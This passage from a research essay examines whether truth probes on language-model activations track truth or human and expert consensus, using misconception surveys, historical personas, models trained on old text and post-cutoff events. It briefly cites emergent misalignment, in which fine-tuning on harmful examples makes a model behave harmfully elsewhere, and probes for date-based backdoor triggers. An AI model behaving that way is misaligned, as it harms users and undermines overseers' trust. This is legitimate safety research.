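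They illustrate the rule with ideal respondents who know how people would vote if the statement were true and how they would vote if it were false. Suppose that 20/21 of people would vote "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 2/3 if it were not. A "yes" voter who is 2/3 sure expects a "yes" share of

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7.

By the same method, a "no" voter who is 5/6 sure expects a "yes" share of 5/7. For Columbia, the "yes" share would be 2/3 if it were the capital and 1/6 if it were not, and "yes" voters expect a share of 1/2 while "no" voters expect 1/4. The table shows the average of these forecasts over all voters.

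| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. With real participants, the rule made 48% fewer wrong decisions than majority vote on the state capitals and 14% fewer on the trivia. It can fail if the participants lack the relevant evidence. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) also gives an example with more than two answers where the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong.

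This makes it harder to interpret a probe that correctly rejects Philadelphia. A model that represented only how many people accept each statement, and how confidently, could not tell the two questions in the table apart. But a model that also represented what people expect others to answer could work out the truth from human opinion alone. The training text probably contains this information. Prelec said in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that in most cases "the expert knows what the non-expert will think", and people who know about Harrisburg sometimes write that others guess Philadelphia. A probe could therefore be tracking the opinion of an informed minority. Items on which the surprisingly popular answer is wrong would test this, and researchers can use the forecasts to find them.

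### Surveys of misconceptions and of experts

Researchers have measured how strongly people believe many misconceptions about psychology. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, asked 375 adults to rate 16 such statements from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), before testing whether a conversation with an AI system would change their minds. The mean rating was 85 for the claim that people learn best in their preferred learning style (such as visual or auditory), 71 for subliminal advertising, 46 for the claim that we use only 10% of our brain, and 22 for astrology. The brain claim is probably the most famous of these, but its mean rating was slightly below the midpoint, so how famous a misconception is doesn't reliably show how strongly people believe it.

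All 16 statements are false according to the survey, so T is constant. If a probe tends to score the popular ones higher, the cause must be something other than truth. The set can be used to estimate γ, though only roughly with 16 items. Estimating β would require true statements rated by the same people.

Mean ratings don't show how many people believe a claim. Ratings of the brain claim had a standard deviation of 33 points, so the mean of 46 could come from a mix of firm believers and firm sceptics. Participants had to rate at least one misconception above 50 to take part, but this excluded only six people and can hardly have changed the averages. A more serious problem is that Corbett and Tangen used language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to help draw up the list, so it may favour errors that models readily recognise as myths.

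Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public measure the share of each group that believes each statement. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has compared scientists with the public on subjects such as genetically modified food, and other surveys have compared economists with ordinary Americans. Many of the questions are about what a government should do or how important a cause is, and these have no truth label, so only the factual questions can be used to test a truth probe.

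Even for those questions, the researcher usually takes the truth label from the experts, who also publish their views in text the model can be trained on. A disagreement between experts and the public can therefore show that a probe doesn't track public opinion, but not that it tracks truth.

Professionals do not always share the view of researchers in their field. Corbett and Tangen cite earlier surveys in which over 90% of teachers endorsed learning styles, despite extensive research showing no benefit. On the learning-styles statement, research findings therefore conflict with the opinion of teachers as well as the public. A probe that classifies the statement as false could still be tracking the opinion of researchers rather than truth.

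### CommonClaim and its labels

Marks and Tegmark took one of their rougher test sets from CommonClaim, a dataset built to record common knowledge instead of truth. Casper, Lin and colleagues created it for *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), in which they wanted to find prompts that would make GPT-3 output obvious falsehoods. They collected 20,000 of the model's statements using openings such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:". Two contractors labelled each statement by how likely they thought a typical person would be to know whether it was true or false.

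A statement counted as true if both contractors chose "true", or if one chose "true" and the other "neither". By this rule, 60% of the statements were true, 22% false and 18% neither. The contractors agreed on 60.5% of the statements and gave opposite labels ("true" and "false") to 11.7%.

Casper and colleagues warn that these labels differ from truth and falsehood. "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" is labeled "true" because it is a common misconception, and "The blue whale is the largest animal to have ever lived on Earth" is labeled "neither" because too few people know it. Later users have sometimes missed this warning. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CommonClaim as a test of whether models can identify true and false statements, with many questions designed to trick them, which is a better description of TruthfulQA.

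A probe that reproduces CommonClaim's labels has learned what two contractors think a typical person would accept, and a probe that tracks truth is marked wrong for rejecting the camel statement. Marks and Tegmark used 4,450 of the statements only for testing, so these labeling errors could lower their probes' measured accuracy, but the probes could not have learned the misconceptions from them.

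The contractors' labels are more useful as a record of what the contractors believed, to which a researcher can add separate truth labels. Casper and colleagues also had ChatGPT label all 20,000 statements, and it labelled "false" about 1,200 that the contractors had labelled "true". Checking those 1,200 against reference works would be an easy way to look for misconceptions. ChatGPT's labels cannot serve as the truth labels, because ChatGPT also makes mistakes.

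A researcher with both sets of labels could train one probe on truth and another on belief, and compare their directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* made a similar comparison using beliefs from past eras and found the belief direction nearly at right angles to the truth direction. This is consistent with a model that represents truth and belief separately. But almost any two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the researcher would also need to check that each probe predicts its own label on new statements.

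### When opinion is more salient than accuracy

A model may represent both truth and opinion, and a method without truth labels may find opinion first. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained further as an assistant. Some methods, such as CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), used no labels. PCA finds the direction along which the activations for opposite answers vary most. Another method trained a probe on labelled number comparisons from Marks and Tegmark, in the hope that it would transfer to harder subjects. They also tested prompting methods, which compare the probabilities that the model gives to answers such as "True" and "False".

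One of their datasets contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for factual accuracy and for political leaning, which are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, the methods' answers matched its leaning better than its accuracy. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better for every method that had no accuracy labels for these statements, except methods that combined many PCA directions. Even the probe trained on number comparisons matched leaning better, although its training labels marked only whether each comparison was true.

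Salience may be only part of the explanation. An eight-billion-parameter model may lack information about whether many political claims are accurate, while their wording often shows which side they come from. If the model lacks that information, a method can only find something other than accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues' experiment with maths problems is less open to this objection. They took grade-school word problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which solution was better. They then added a sentence to the prompt such as "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 12", choosing the professor's answer at random from the two solutions. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points compared with the unmodified problems. The model therefore had information about the solutions that the methods used less well once the sentence was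 added.

Changes of style had much less effect. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, and most stayed within two when one solution was in the past or future tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. However, one person's stated view is not consensus, and Farquhar and colleagues had already found that label-free probes can pick up the view of a character in the prompt.

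A related experiment mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give the opinions middling scores and spread the maths solutions widely between true and false. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½·Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores for the maths solutions and X is an equal mixture of scores for maths and politics. The value is 50% if both kinds of text get the same distribution of scores, and it approaches 100% if the opinions all score close to the maths average. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same work, adds that one prompting method came to classify all the liberal answers as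 correct. This method repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as examples.

Canavan and colleagues tried several remedies, with limited success. The PCA combinations avoided political leaning on the PolitiFact statements but failed on a similar test with toxic and sexually explicit comments. The normalisation method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which aims to reduce the influence of such distracting features, did not noticeably improve accuracy when the prompt contained the professor's view.

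### Balancing leaning and wording

Many disagreements between experts and the public follow party lines. If most of the popular errors in a test come from one party's supporters, a probe that tracks the other party's beliefs will seem to track truth. To prevent this, a researcher can survey supporters of both parties and record l, the share of left-wing respondents who accept a statement minus the share of right-wing respondents who do. Each of the four cells should then contain equal numbers of statements with positive and negative l, with similar magnitudes. The researcher can also add a term λ·l to the fitted equation and use λ to measure how strongly the probe tracks political leaning.

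A probe trained on balanced truth labels can learn to ignore leaning. Balancing exposes when a label-free method mistakes leaning for truth, but does not prevent it. The mistake occurred with the PolitiFact statements even though accuracy and leaning were already uncorrelated in them.

A probe can also separate the statements by style if those taken from scientific reports contain technical terms and qualifications while the popular errors are short and confident. As with the statements about Istanbul and Ankara, they should all have the same plain form, and each word that determines their truth, such as "rises" or "falls", should appear equally often in true and false statements.

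*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides a way to check the result by training a classifier on the wording of the statements alone, without the model's activations, and comparing its accuracy with the probe's. On most of the truth datasets the paper examined, this classifier did little better than chance. When trained on the city statements and their negations and tested on negated Spanish translations, it scored 0.50. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same transfer with the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, so wording cannot explain their success.

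Wording may explain one of the failures. A classifier trained on the wording of "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers come first in true statements. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored almost as badly, at 0.07, while the one on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. For a dataset of experts and the public, a researcher should check whether a classifier can predict belief and leaning, as well as truth, from the wording.

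### Separating truth from expert opinion

The table shows how three simple probes would score true statements, depending on who accepts them. For false statements with the opposite pattern of belief, the 1s and 0s swap.

| Who accepts the true statement | Truth probe | Expert probe | Public probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and the public | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experts only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The public only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
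| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two rows distinguish a truth probe from an expert probe, and they are hard to fill. If experts are right about 95% of the statements, a set of 400 has only 20 that separate the two probes.

Experts can be badly wrong as a group when they share a bias. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals and MIT graduate students to estimate the market prices of 90 artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared assumption once per person. This study has all three measurements, since the researchers knew the prices and surveyed both groups. However, the questions are about pictures, and a language model may have no information about an obscure painting's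 price.

Published findings that later failed to replicate are easier to turn into test statements. An early study reported that holding an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone, and a larger study later found no such effect. A three-way test would need many such findings, a survey of experts taken before the replications, and a survey of the public. One failed replication doesn't prove that an effect is absent, so findings that failed to replicate in several large studies are safer to label false.

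If the model's training text includes the replication, it probably also includes the experts' change of mind, so a probe that follows current expert opinion will pass. If the text stops before the replication, it may contain no evidence that the finding is wrong. The most useful findings are those with a failed replication that is in the training text but that few people have noticed, so most papers still cite the original result. The researcher would have to confirm with a survey that experts still believe the finding, and show separately that the model can recall the replication.

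## Beliefs of past eras: statements once accepted and now known to be false

In the 1880s, physicists believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether filled space and carried light waves, but later physicists abandoned this idea. The history of science contains many such errors. Truth labels for these old beliefs are more reliable than labels for recent findings that failed to replicate, because the evidence against the old beliefs has accumulated for decades.

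The statement that the aether transmits light is a conflict item for the consensus of 1882 but an agreement item for the consensus of today's physicists, who correctly reject the aether. If a model was trained mostly on modern text, old errors can show whether its truth score follows the beliefs of a past era, but not whether it follows current opinion. For a model trained only on text from before 1913, the consensus is that the aether exists.

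### Sorting statements by truth and era

Sturgeon, Africa and Black used old errors in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to test whether a model playing a historical figure changes only its output or also its internal representation of truth. They chose historical figures because it is hard to say what a fictional character considers true. They sorted the statements for each figure by whether modern consensus accepts them and whether the figure would have accepted them. The table shows examples for Charles Darwin in about 1882.

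| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **True today** | era-true: "Species evolve by natural selection." | era-disbelieved: "The continents drift across the Earth." |
| **False today** | era-believed: "The luminiferous aether transmits light." | era-false: "The Sun orbits the Earth." |

Other categories include modern truths and two control sets, one of neutral truths and one of egregious falsehoods. Each category has 120 statements per figure, and the main results cover 15 figures. Ten are real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five are types of person, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

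The main comparison is between false statements that people in the figure's time believed (era-believed) and false statements that they did not (era-false). Because both kinds are false, truth cannot explain a difference in how a probe scores them. The difference between their mean scores measures the effect of that era's consensus on the probe's scores for false statements.

The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. Sturgeon and colleagues trained them on four of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so the probes did not learn from the historical statements.

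### Scores without a persona

Running the model without a persona is the most direct check on whether old beliefs affect the truth score. An appendix to the study gives three mean scores, taken before the logistic function, that appear to come from this condition: 0.41 for era-true statements, −1.10 for era-believed ones and −0.97 for era-false ones. The falsehoods that people once believed scored slightly lower than those they rejected, and both scored far below the truths. The plotted averages for the two kinds of falsehood are also nearly the same at every layer.

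Another appendix compares the two kinds of true statement at layer 30 of Llama. Without a persona, era-disbelieved truths scored 0.24 lower than era-true ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If both appendices use the same scale, all four means can be calculated.

| | Accepted then | Rejected then |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| **False** | −1.10 | −0.97 |

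The truth effect is the average of 1.51 and 1.14, or about 1.3. The consensus effect is the average of 0.24 and −0.13, or about 0.06. These are rough estimates, partly because Sturgeon and colleagues did not match the era-disbelieved and era-true statements by topic.

Scores also vary widely between statements. For example, the data card for an earlier version of the study, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), gives standard deviations for Darwin in Qwen of 5.14 for era-believed statements and 4.38 for era-false ones. With 120 of each, the difference between their means has a standard error of about 0.6. Averaging over 15 historical figures would reduce this to about 0.16. If Llama's scores vary as much, the difference of 0.13 between the two kinds of falsehood could easily be chance, and a small consensus effect could go unnoticed.

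This is reasonable evidence that the truth score does not follow what people believed in the past. But a probe that followed modern consensus would produce the same four means, because the study's truth labels are based on modern consensus. Some of the old errors may still be popular, since about half of the era-believed statements for each figure were meant to be general misconceptions of the time. A survey could identify the ones today's public still accepts, and those would be conflict items for current opinion too.

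### What a persona changes

Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in four ways. They described the figure in a system prompt, placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the model's context, fine-tuned the model on in-character replies to 300 prompts, or used open character training, a more thorough kind of fine-tuning.

They measured the effect with a "protection gap":

gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score)

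At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.46 with 32 biographical answers, 0.86 with the system prompt, 0.93 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.56 with open character training. The gap was positive for at least 14 of the 15 figures under every method.

At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the average score of every category, by 1.61 for era-true statements, 1.88 for era-false ones and 0.91 for era-believed ones. The gap was positive because the era-believed statements, the old errors, fell least. A positive gap therefore does not mean that the model came to treat those errors as true.

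Those shifts may not measure truth well, because the probes were trained on plain text and the personas used a chat format. When Sturgeon and colleagues put Marks and Tegmark's statements into that format, the probe no longer ranked true statements above false ones better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama. At layer 56 its AUROC was 0.92, so the results from that layer deserve more weight.

The size of the gap also depends on the layer. With 32 biographical answers, the gap in Qwen was 2.56 at layer 20, according to the earlier version's data card, and 1.18 at layer 24 in the later version. Raw scores can have a different scale at each layer, so neither number alone shows how far the model moved towards the figure's beliefs.

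Part of the gap has little to do with the historical figure. In Llama, biographical answers about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30. Two controls also produced gaps. Answers about other historical people produced one three-quarters as large (0.67), and neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica produced one of about 0.33. In Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap. The blog post on the study describes the controls as failing to reproduce the effect, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama.

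To measure movement towards truth, Sturgeon and colleagues put the scores on a common scale:

z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

Here s is a probe score, and m_F and m_T are the model's mean scores for false and true reference statements. On this scale, 0 is typical of a falsehood and 1 of a truth. Ordinary persona fine-tuning raised the values for statements believed in the persona's era by only about 0.05. The model could therefore speak as Darwin while its truth scores for statements about the aether stayed close to those of other falsehoods.

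Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave harmfully on many others. In Llama, emergent misalignment raised the probe's scores for false statements that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators by an average of 0.28. The comparison shows that the probe can detect a larger shift. But the two tests used different statements as well as different training, and the misaligned model's scores for ordinary false facts rose by only 0.01. To match the amount of misalignment training, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 examples of Ada Lovelace's replies. Scores for the old errors then rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model's historical falsehoods.

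Open character training moved the truth score further. In Llama, it raised the scores of era-believed statements by 0.20 more than those of era-false ones, and lowered the scores of era-disbelieved truths by 0.15 more than those of era-true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues measured these differences with probes retrained on the altered model. The first difference was 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 when they kept that probe's direction and updated only the reference means. The size of the measured shift therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference means, although the difference was positive in all three cases.

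The models' behaviour is consistent with the small shift under ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions of Llama defended only 14% of the old errors when users challenged them, compared with 65% of the era-true statements. The Darwin persona, for example, withdrew its claim about the aether and said it was not a physicist.

### A separate direction for past belief

To compare past belief with truth, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods that a past era accepted from falsehoods it did not. The probe reached 95.2% accuracy, so the model's activations contain information about this difference. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

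The right angle does not prove that past belief has no effect on the truth score. Suppose that each statement has two features, x₁ and x₂, and that the truth score is x₁. Era-believed statements are on average 0.5 higher on x₁ and 1 higher on x₂ than era-false ones. Within each group, both features have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The best linear classifier for separating the groups uses x₂ alone, because the difference in x₂, given the correlation, predicts the whole difference in x₁. The classifier's direction is then perpendicular to the truth direction, even though the truth score is on average 0.5 higher for era-believed statements. The nearly equal mean scores without a persona are therefore better evidence than the right angle.

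The probe may also have learned to recognise a statement's topic instead of whether people of the era believed it. The instructions for generating era-believed statements asked for superseded theories, while those for era-false statements also asked for invented historical events. Sturgeon and colleagues call the direction "era-endorsement" in one appendix and "era-topic" in another. As with the surveys of experts and the public, a classifier given only the wording would show how much of the 95.2% comes from the text.

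### Labels, old vocabulary and known obsolescence

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements from a description of each figure's period and knowledge, so the belief labels record a modern language model's guess about what people believed. The instructions for Darwin give phlogiston, the substance once thought to be released in burning, as an example of a suitable belief, although chemists had abandoned it decades before 1882. No survey from 1882 can supply the labels, but an encyclopedia or textbook from the right decade would be a better source than the model, because a researcher could point to the page that states the belief as fact.

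A probe could also give an old theory a low score because of its wording, since modern writers use "luminiferous aether" almost entirely when discussing discarded physics. Modern text also often describes such theories as obsolete, which could affect the score in the same way as the "known myth" feature that could help a probe reject famous misconceptions. This might hide a consensus effect if past belief raised a theory's score and its reputation as obsolete lowered it by the same amount.

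The dispute over the aether can be put into ordinary words. Physicists in 1882 thought that light, like sound, needed something to travel through.

| | Accepted in 1882 | Rejected in 1882 |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Sound waves need a medium." | "Light waves can travel without a medium." |
| **False** | "Light waves need a medium." | "Sound waves can travel without a medium." |

This set is balanced in the same way as the one about Istanbul and Ankara. Both accepted statements contain "need", but adding negated versions can break that pattern. For example, "Light waves cannot travel without a medium" is false and was accepted, while "Sound waves do not need a medium" is false and was rejected.

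These statements still cannot show whether a model represents truth or the views of modern physicists, because modern physicists are right about all of them. Telling the two apart requires a model that has not learned modern physics.

### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, mostly from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie*, by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, describes a larger model, talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. A third project, Ranke-4B, has models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models for Polish.

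"Light waves need a medium" is false, but most of the physicists whose work could be in TypewriterLM's training data believed it. A modern model that rejects the statement may only be reproducing the current view, but that view is almost absent from TypewriterLM's training data.

No published study seems to have trained a truth probe on any of these models. Researchers have instead tested whether the models contain information about events after their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues gave them descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how probable each model rated the text. The historical models assigned lower probability to descriptions of events around and after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model showed no such drop.

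*Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, also uses "probing" a cutoff in its title to mean measuring the probability the model assigns to text about different years. That probability began to fall before the nominal cutoff of 1840, because many of the court chronicles in the training text end in 1820. This kind of test shows how much text about a period a model was trained on, but not whether the model represents a statement as true, because an unfamiliar truth can be just as improbable as a falsehood.

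The models' limited knowledge would make probe results hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned models about events before their cutoffs. Answers had to include the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | English before 1931 | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English, 1700–1913 | 6.2% |
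| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | English before 1900 | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | British, 1837–1899 | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | London, 1800–1875 | 0.0% |

The test events differ somewhat between models because the models have different cutoffs. They also include only events that a modern language model could recall, which favours events that are still famous. Even so, most of the tested models recall too little for a failed probe to be strong evidence.

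Before instruction tuning, talkie recalled only 2.9% of the events. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer questions, so the original model could contain more information than its answers show. A truth probe needs only activations, so it can work on the original model. Using the original model also avoids modern influence from talkie's instruction tuning, which used a language model as a judge.

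### Testing a truth probe on a historical model

The probe would first need training statements that suit the period. Number comparisons that are true now were also true in 1913, but many statements about which country a city is in were not. The style of the wording can also affect a model's accuracy. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a commonsense test in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A researcher should therefore check that the probe separates uncontroversial truths from falsehoods in period wording before testing it on disputed statements.

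Talkie is the most convenient model for such an experiment because it has a modern counterpart. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's list of models, includes one with the same architecture and amount of training computation, intended for comparisons between old and modern text. A researcher could train a truth probe on each model and put the scores on the z scale used for the personas. The effect of the old consensus would then be

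D = (z_EB − z_EF) in talkie − (z_EB − z_EF) in the modern model,

where EB and EF stand for era-believed and era-false statements. Both models would see the same sentences, so D would remove differences in wording and subject that affect them equally. It would not remove the effect of a phrase that was ordinary in 1930 and now suggests an obsolete theory, so plain wording would still be necessary.

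A large positive D would show that the truth score depends on which statements are accepted in the training text, but not that the score tracks consensus instead of the model's own conclusion. A model trained only on books that support the aether may have good grounds for concluding that light needs a medium, and a direct translator would then report this error too.

Better test statements are truths that most writers rejected even though the evidence was already in print. Continental drift is a good candidate for talkie. Alfred Wegener's book, which presented evidence from fossils and the shapes of coastlines, appeared in English in 1924, but most geologists rejected the theory until the 1960s. If talkie's text includes this evidence, "The continents drift across the Earth" is a conflict item that the model could, in principle, judge correctly even though the experts of its time did not.

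If the probe scored continental drift high and "The continents have always been where they are now" low, that would be evidence that it does not follow majority opinion. One such result could be a coincidence, so the test would need many disputes of this kind. A low score for drift would be harder to interpret, because Wegener had no convincing explanation of what moved the continents, and a careful reader in 1930 could reasonably have rejected his theory.

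The Ranke-4B models allow a different comparison because their training data have different cutoffs. Astronomers came to accept in the 1920s that there are galaxies beyond the Milky Way, so a researcher could compare this statement's truth score in models with cutoffs before and after the change. The score would probably rise, but the rise could come from either the astronomers' new opinion or the distance measurements that persuaded them, since both entered the text at about the same time.

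Later text can also get into the training data. Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly identified the American president in 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff. They traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, to a publication catalogued under the year its series began. Such leaks were rare in their test, and no model correctly recalled more than 0.1% of later events by the strict standard. But the test covered historical events, not scientific theories. If talkie gave continental drift a high score, a researcher would have to search its training text for later geology before concluding that the model had inferred the theory from Wegener's evidence.

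## Events after the training cutoff

The training text of a modern model also ends at some date. Later events look like convenient test items because no document in the training data should report them. Suppose that a model's cutoff is the end of 2023. It has different amounts of evidence about three kinds of later truth:

- a changed fact, such as "Leo XIV is the pope", where the training text names Francis instead
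- a new fact, such as "A container ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024", which no earlier text mentions
- a forecastable event, such as "Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election", for which there was already some evidence in 2023

Most people today accept all three statements, so the statements are agreement items for current opinion. The statement about Leo conflicts only with the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text, and the model has no better evidence than they had. A direct translator would also name Francis, so a low score here does not count against a probe. A low score for the statement about the bridge shows only that the model has no information about the collapse. Researchers can supply the missing evidence by finetuning the model on synthetic documents, but that is a different test.

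Statements about events after the training cutoff are most useful as a control. If the model has no evidence about an event, a probe that reads the model's own conclusions should separate true statements from false ones no better than chance, an AUROC of about 0.5. If the probe does better, it is responding to how plausible the statements are, or the training data contains text from after the cutoff.

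A model can answer a fair number of questions about events after its training cutoff from plausibility alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected 225 facts, on subjects such as drug labels, finance and sport, that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported cutoff among the models it tested. Without a search engine, a model called Luna still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model whether it had any basis for judging false claims about recent events. The model reported no basis for 55–63% of the claims about events such as the bridge collapse and the Paris Olympics, but for only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum, a subject of many older conspiracy theories. These percentages rely on the model's own reports.

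To check whether text about later events leaked into the training data, a researcher could test statements about random outcomes, such as winning lottery numbers, and pair each with a random wrong value. The model cannot infer the right numbers from what is plausible, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 would suggest a leak. An AUROC of 0.5 would be weaker evidence against a leak, because models often fail to memorise such details.

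### Dating the cutoff

Developers state a cutoff to warn users when a model's answers become unreliable, but the model may still have information from after that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one, and that a system prompt can also leak later information. The release date is a safer limit. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that it is a hard upper bound for models with published weights, but less reliable for models available only through a company's servers. Probing usually requires the weights, so this exception seldom matters here.

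Most of a model's information may be much older than its newest text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that several models assigned to monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They call the month whose versions were most probable the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For three models trained on the Pile dataset, this was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. But the RedPajama model's effective cutoff was in 2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023.

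Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses slightly different versions of the same article. The newest copy of an article may therefore be only one of many in the training data.

A change shortly before the cutoff may make a better conflict item than any event after it. For example, if a country changed its prime minister a few months before the model's newest text, most documents would name the old prime minister and a few would report the change. A probe that follows most of the text would favour the old name, while a truth probe would favour the new one if the model has learned of the change. The statement needs a date, such as "In March 2023, the prime minister was...", because the older documents were correct when written.

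Another way to deal with blurred cutoffs is to check every item. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. Each model first answers without supporting text, which shows which questions it can already answer correctly. A correct answer about a later event may come from a leak, a good inference or a lucky guess.

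### Probes on later events

Price and colleagues trained probes on model activations that distinguished events before a model's training cutoff from later ones with about 90% accuracy (*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, 2024). If the true statements in a test come mostly from before the cutoff and the false ones from after it, a probe could separate them by date alone, so both sets should describe events from the same months.

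Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, probed OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on events after 25 March 2025. They made each multiple-choice question open-ended and had models of three sizes answer it 11 times. They then dropped every question that any model answered correctly even once.

Ye and colleagues trained linear probes to separate correct answers from incorrect ones and reported the average score of the correct answers. It was 78–83% for questions based on web text in the training data and 51–64% for the later events. Although this looks like a probe losing its signal where the model has no information, the filter may explain much of the drop, because the average was about 81–83% for current-events questions without it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the filter selects questions the models fail. The average is also hard to interpret, because a probe that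 scored every answer highly would also get a high average.

They also used a classifier that scored all four options and chose the highest-scoring one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the filtered questions from Wikipedia's coverage of current events, it was right 53% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter model, 49% with the 13-billion one and 60% with the 32-billion one. None of the models had produced these answers in the open version. The classifier was probably responding to the options' plausibility or wording, though the models may also have recognised some answers they could not recall. On the web questions, the classifier scored 83–86% with all three models, and some of that success could have the same causes.

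### Crowd forecasts and the selection trap

Forecasting questions come with a record of what people expected. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade shares that pay 100 cents if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of 30% (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) uses markets on whether a company will mention a particular word in its next earnings call. The price before the call shows what probability the crowd gave on that date, and the transcript later provides a truth label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

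A crowd is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Real markets can come close to this. In *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026), the average gap between the market's probabilities and the actual frequencies was under four percentage points.

If a researcher uses unlikely events that happened as true-disbelieved items, a worse forecaster can score higher. Suppose a calibrated crowd gave each of 100 events a 30% chance, and 30 of them happened. The researcher keeps only those 30 for the test. A probe that gives every event a probability of 0.3, because the model has the same evidence as the crowd, gets all 30 wrong with a cut-off at 0.5. A probe that gives every event a probability of 0.7 gets all 30 right, although its forecasts are much worse across the full 100.

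The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Probability given to every event | Brier score on the 30 that happened | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

Filling all four cells does not solve this. Suppose we add 100 events that the crowd put at 70%, of which 70 happened, and the probe again agrees with the crowd. Its mean score is 0.7 for believed events and 0.3 for disbelieved ones, whether or not they happened. The truth effect is zero and the consensus effect is 0.4. A pure consensus probe would give these scores, but so would a direct translator if the model had only the crowd's evidence.

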